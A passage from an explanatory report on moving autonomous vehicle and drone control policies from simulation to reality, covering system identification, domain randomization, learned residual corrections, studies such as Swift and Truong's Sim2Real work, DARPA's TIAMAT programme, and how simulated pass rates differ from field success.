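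Testers can allow for such a change if they know the new mix of conditions and every condition in it occurred on the range. If no condition is more than w times as common in the new theatre as it was on the range, the failure rate can't be more than w times as high. In this example, haze is six times as common, so an upper limit of 5% failures on the range becomes 30% in the theatre. If a condition in the theatre never occurred on the range, w is infinite and the old trials set no limit.

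A new opponent is a bigger problem than new weather because he can choose the conditions. Suppose a bound on the drone's tracking error covers 95% of random situations, and the other 5% are mostly those in which a truck drives under trees. Once drivers learn this, they will stay under trees whenever they can, and the situations outside the bound will become the usual ones. Testers can correct for this by reweighting the old flights only if they know how much the drivers will change their behavior.

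When a unit arrives, it can check an old bound with a few new paired tests. If the bound still covers 95% of cases, four or more violations in 20 pairs would occur less than 2% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to stop relying on the bound. Three or fewer violations would be only mildly reassuring, because that result would still occur about 65% of the time if the true violation rate had tripled to 15%.

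## Accurate physics or broad randomization

When paired tests show that a simulator is wrong, engineers can correct the simulator or train the policy to tolerate the error. To correct it, they improve its equations and use system identification, which estimates the simulator's parameters from real measurements. They usually make a policy tolerant through domain randomization, which trains the policy in many different, inexact versions of the simulator.

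### Fitting the simulator to the vehicle

System identification starts with a log of a real drive or flight. Engineers replay the logged commands in the simulator and adjust its parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ |x_real(t) − x_sim(t, θ)|²

Here x is the vehicle's position and speed, and the sum covers every moment t in the log.

The log has to include the right manoeuvres. Suppose a drone in level flight accelerates at T − kv², where T is its forward thrust per kilogram, k its drag coefficient and v its speed. Its top speed is 20 metres a second if T is 8 and k is 0.02, but also if T is 6 and k is 0.015. A log of steady flight at top speed fits both pairs of values, but with the lower pair the simulated drone accelerates from a standstill 25% more slowly. Engineers need a log with some hard acceleration to tell which pair is right.

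The correct parameter values also change over time. Aljalbout and colleagues note that wear alters the stiffness and vibration of parts, and that temperature affects motors and sensors. A simulator fitted to flight data therefore describes the vehicle as it was during those flights.

### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average score over a distribution of simulators:

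π* = arg max E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Here ξ is one set of simulator parameters, p is the distribution that engineers draw it from, and J is the reward that policy π collects on average with those parameters. In practice, engineers proceed as follows:

1. They choose what to vary, such as mass, drag, wind and sensor delay, and set a range for each.
2. They draw a new set of values before each simulated run.
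3. After each batch of runs, the training program makes the actions that scored well more likely, whatever the settings were.
4. They repeat this until the average score stops rising.
5. They try the policy on the real vehicle and change the ranges if it fails.

Maximizing the average success rate can produce a policy with a serious weakness. Suppose strong wind occurs in 10% of training runs. One policy succeeds in 98% of the other runs but never in strong wind, so it averages 88%. Another succeeds 85% of the time in any wind. Training will select the first, although a unit on a windy coast would need the second. Engineers can instead train for the worst case in the range, though this lowers the average somewhat.

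Broad randomization dates from the 1990s. Nick Jakobi and colleagues at the University of Sussex evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot and found that they transferred best when the simulated noise roughly matched the real noise. In 1997 Jakobi proposed modelling only the few features that a behaviour needs and varying everything else so much that no controller could rely on it. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues applied a similar approach to images, training a detector on crude renderings with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2018 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomized physical properties such as mass and friction in simulations of a robot arm pushing a puck.

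### When randomization works, and what it costs

Randomization works best when reality lies within the range covered and the policy can identify the conditions it is in. Suppose a drone can brake at anywhere from 2 to 4 metres per second squared, depending on its load, and often has only 12.5 metres to stop. With a light load, it could safely fly at 10 metres a second. A policy that can't detect the load has to stay below 7.1 metres a second, the safe limit for the heaviest load, which makes it 29% slower than necessary when the load is light. A policy with memory can brake for half a second, measure whether it lost 1 metre a second or 2, and choose its speed accordingly. Peng's policy had a memory for this reason.

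The more parameters are randomized, the harder it is to include the true value of every one. If each of ten independent parameters has a range with a 95% chance of including its true value, the chance that all ten ranges do is only 60% (0.95¹⁰). Raising that to 95% requires a 99.5% chance for each range. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, each range must then be about 43% wider, and the number of combinations at a given spacing grows about 35-fold. The policy needs more training to learn them all, and it becomes more cautious because many are harsher than anything it will meet.

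A randomization range that misses the real value may do no harm if the policy doesn't depend on that parameter. Real parameters are also rarely independent. A heavier drone usually has stronger motors, for example, so drawing mass and thrust separately produces simulated drones that nobody would build and trains the policy to cope with them.

Randomizing over a wider range does not prepare a policy for an effect that every version of the simulator leaves out. For example, if engineers vary the soil's softness but not its strength, the policy will learn the wrong stopping distances for wet ground, however long it trains.

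### Learning corrections from real flights

Engineers can also keep an imperfect simulator and learn a correction from real data, often called a residual model. The next state becomes

s′ = f(s, a) + r(s, a)

where f is the simulator's prediction for state s and action a, and r is the correction. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone turning at 15 metres a second accelerates sideways at 30 metres per second squared, but flight logs show 27. The correction for that state is −3. Without it, the simulated turn has a radius of 7.5 metres and the real one 8.3, so after a quarter turn the real drone is about 80 centimetres wide of where the policy expected to be.

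Unlike the discrepancy that testers use to adjust a predicted success rate, this correction acts at every time step, so a policy can train inside the corrected simulator. But it is reliable only near states reached in the real flights. If a retrained policy flies faster or turns harder, engineers have to collect data on the new manoeuvres and fit the correction again.

The best-known example is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty of flying at the drone's physical limits while estimating its speed and position from onboard sensors alone. According to the University of Zurich, a neural network finds the gates in the camera image, and software combines these detections with readings from inertial sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues trained the control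 policy in simulation, using residual models fitted to real data. These models corrected the simulated motion and perception, so the policy could practise with realistic errors in its estimated position.

In June 2022 Swift raced human champions on a track 25 metres square, with seven gates, in a hangar near Zurich. It won 15 of 25 races, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*, and its fastest lap beat the best human lap by half a second. The races are strong evidence that a policy trained in a corrected simulator can match champions on a real track. They don't show that Swift was better than the champions overall, since a drone exactly as good as them would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time.

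Learned corrections also suited the hangar because conditions there hardly changed. NEDO, a Japanese government research agency, reports that Swift could not adapt to conditions unlike its training, such as very bright lighting, and that the human pilots adapted better. In a commentary summarized in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon listed wind, changing light, less distinct gates and other drones among the problems still to solve. A military drone would face most of these on its first mission, usually over ground where nobody has collected flight data.

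### A robot that learned more from less physics

The best evidence against adding detail comes from Truong, Rudolph and colleagues' *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022). They trained policies to steer four-legged robots to a given point through unfamiliar buildings. The policy chose a speed and direction once a second. In the detailed simulators, a controller turned that speed and direction into leg movements, and the physics ran at 240 steps a second. The simple simulator left out the leg movements and placed the robot where the chosen velocity would have taken it.

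Truong and colleagues then ran the policies on Spot, a commercial robot, in an office lobby. Each kind of policy made 15 real runs, three on each of five routes:

| Training simulator | Simulated success | Real success | Average times within 20 cm of an obstacle, real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, detailed physics | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, detailed physics | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
| Habitat, simple motion | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |
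| Habitat, simple motion with measured errors | 80% | 100% | 2.8 |

The simple simulator clearly produced the better policies here, although five routes through one lobby are weak evidence about other buildings. Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that policies trained in the detailed simulators learned habits specific to the simulated physics. For a smaller robot, policies trained in the detailed version of Habitat succeeded 50% of the time there but only 22% in iGibson, which uses the same physics engine. The second is that the simple simulator was much faster, giving a policy about 500 million steps of practice in three days, while a detailed one gave 50 million in seven. The experiment doesn't show how policies trained in the detailed simulators would have done with equal practice.

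"Lower fidelity" also applies only to the robot's motion. The virtual rooms came from over 1,000 scans of real buildings, so the walls and furniture were realistic. Truong and colleagues could leave the legs out of the simulation because Spot's own controller handles walking well. In the simulated air-combat experiment with five aircraft, relying on a separate controller in a similar way failed completely when the F-22's controller had the wrong settings.

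The study in the last row of the table combined simple simulated motion with measurements of the robot. The team recorded 6,000 differences between the velocity it commanded and the velocity Spot achieved, then drew random errors from the same distribution during training. This led the robot to take more direct routes in the real lobby. The method is domain randomization with ranges set by data, and it took far less work than modelling Spot's legs, whose control software is secret.

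### DARPA's programme on imprecise models

DARPA is testing a broader version of the same idea in its Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT) programme. DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023) says that training in detailed military simulators can take months or years. Programme manager Alvaro Velasquez argued that modelling everything in high fidelity makes software overfit to the simulation, and that varied, low-fidelity simulators would produce data much faster. DARPA hopes to cut the transfer to a real vehicle from weeks or months to a single day.

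In *From Abstraction to Reality*, Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) argue that the Air Force's 24-hour planning window leaves no time to build and train in a detailed model of a new place, and that domain randomization usually assumes a small sim-to-real gap. TIAMAT therefore varies whole simulators, from simple grid worlds to 3D buildings, and links them through shared concepts called semantic anchors. For example, all doors provide access, however different they look. Engineers later use a vehicle's real-world experience to correct the simulators.

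The reasoning is plausible but has little published support. Noorani and colleagues claim that detailed simulation leads to overfitting, citing a study by Truong and colleagues that left out leg physics but kept realistic rooms. A shared concept may also be too abstract for the task. A robot can know that doors provide access without knowing whether it is strong enough to push a particular door open.

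TIAMAT's competitions could provide better evidence. In Phase 1, teams get an hour to explore unfamiliar simulated environments before their software receives a new task. Phase 2 uses a real four-legged robot and allows eight hours of practice on the terrain. The organisers plan to build a matching simulation and measure the difference in performance, which would amount to a set of paired tests. As of August 2026, DARPA's official programme page, *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, listed no results.

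*VL-Nav* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2025), from one funded team, describes a robot that searches for objects from vague instructions, such as finding suitable clothes for a rainy day. The robot succeeded in 83% of Phase 1's simulated indoor navigation tasks and 75% of the outdoor ones. Its success rate averaged 86% across four real environments, which looks like a transfer with no loss.

The real tasks were much easier, though. Each involved finding a single described object, such as a tall white trash bin, and the robot was different. A basic method that heads for the nearest unexplored area succeeded in 0% to 8% of the simulated tasks and 33% to 56% of the real ones. Du and colleagues also built their system on vision and language models that others had already trained on large datasets. Its success is good evidence for using such models, but it hardly tests whether training in crude simulators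 works.

### Physics that has to be right

Truong and colleagues agree that some tasks, such as walking control and handling objects with robot hands, need detailed physics. Common simulators treat contact as a few points or as springs, while real materials deform and alternate between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy trained with such a model may let objects slip from the robot's grip. But they also report that policies for assembly and walking have transferred successfully from simulators with imperfect contact models. Accurate contact physics therefore isn't always necessary, and it probably matters most where a small slip ruins the task.

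The evidence on soil is clearer, but it concerns prediction. In NATO's trials at the Keweenaw Research Center, simple soil models predicted poorly how a vehicle would climb a sand slope, and complex ones did better. Randomizing the soil might teach a driving policy to cope with many kinds of sand, but it wouldn't predict whether the vehicle can climb a particular slope, which is what a commander needs to know.

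With radar, the choice between accurate physics and randomization depends on the part of the image. In experiments with the SAMPLE dataset, smoothing out the speckle and changing the backgrounds helped classifiers trained on synthetic images, which suggests that those details don't need to be exact. The target's shape needs to be accurate because it identifies the vehicle. Suppose two vehicles differ in length by 40 centimetres. If engineers randomly stretch or shrink both models by up to 50 centimetres, length alone no longer separates them reliably, and the classifier learns to rely less on it.

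### A pass rate is not a field success rate

In Truong's experiment, adding measured errors left real-world success at 100% but lowered simulated success from 93% to 80%. The drop could be chance, since each condition had only 15 simulated runs, but harsher training conditions often lower simulated success.

The share of randomized runs that a system passes depends on which conditions engineers chose to simulate. Suppose they draw wind speeds evenly between 0 and 20 metres a second, and a drone succeeds whenever the wind is below 12. It passes 60% of the runs. On a coast where the wind stays below 12 on half the missions, it will succeed 50% of the time, even though the simulator models the drone accurately.

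Developers could also raise the pass rate from 60% to 80% without changing the drone, by narrowing the range of wind speeds to 0 to 15. Testers should therefore set the distribution themselves and report success at each wind speed as well as the overall rate. A unit can then weight these results by its own weather records. Without those records, testers can still use the overall rate to compare two versions of the software, provided both are tested at the same sampled wind speeds.

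### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on why the system fails:

| Cause of failure | Best first step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed property has the wrong value | Measure it | A drone's drag |
| A condition changes between missions | Randomize it, and give the policy a memory | Wind or payload |
| Small errors recur in conditions that engineers can revisit | Learn a correction from real data | Hard turns on a race track |
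| The simulator lacks an effect | Add the physics | A towline, or the lost strength of wet soil |
| Nobody can measure the value | Randomize widely and accept a safety margin | The range of an enemy missile |

Most projects will need more than one of these. Have Remy, for example, combined random settings with increasingly detailed simulators.

Engineers can also use randomized runs to decide what to measure. If a drone's success rate falls from 95% to 40% as drag rises from the bottom of its range to the top, but barely changes with battery temperature, they should use their flight time to measure drag. A good measurement then lets them narrow the range and recover some of the lost performance. The drone that had to allow for braking at between 2 and 4 metres per second squared could fly at only 7.1 metres per second. If a few braking tests with its usual load narrowed that range to between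 3.5 and 4, it could fly at 9.4 metres per second.

More accurate physics takes more work to write and check against real data, and it slows training. The extra effort makes sense for a fighter that will serve for decades, or when one failure could kill someone. For a cheap drone whose software changes every month, a detailed model might be out of date before it was finished, and a rough simulator that randomizes a few parameters over well-measured ranges would probably be better.
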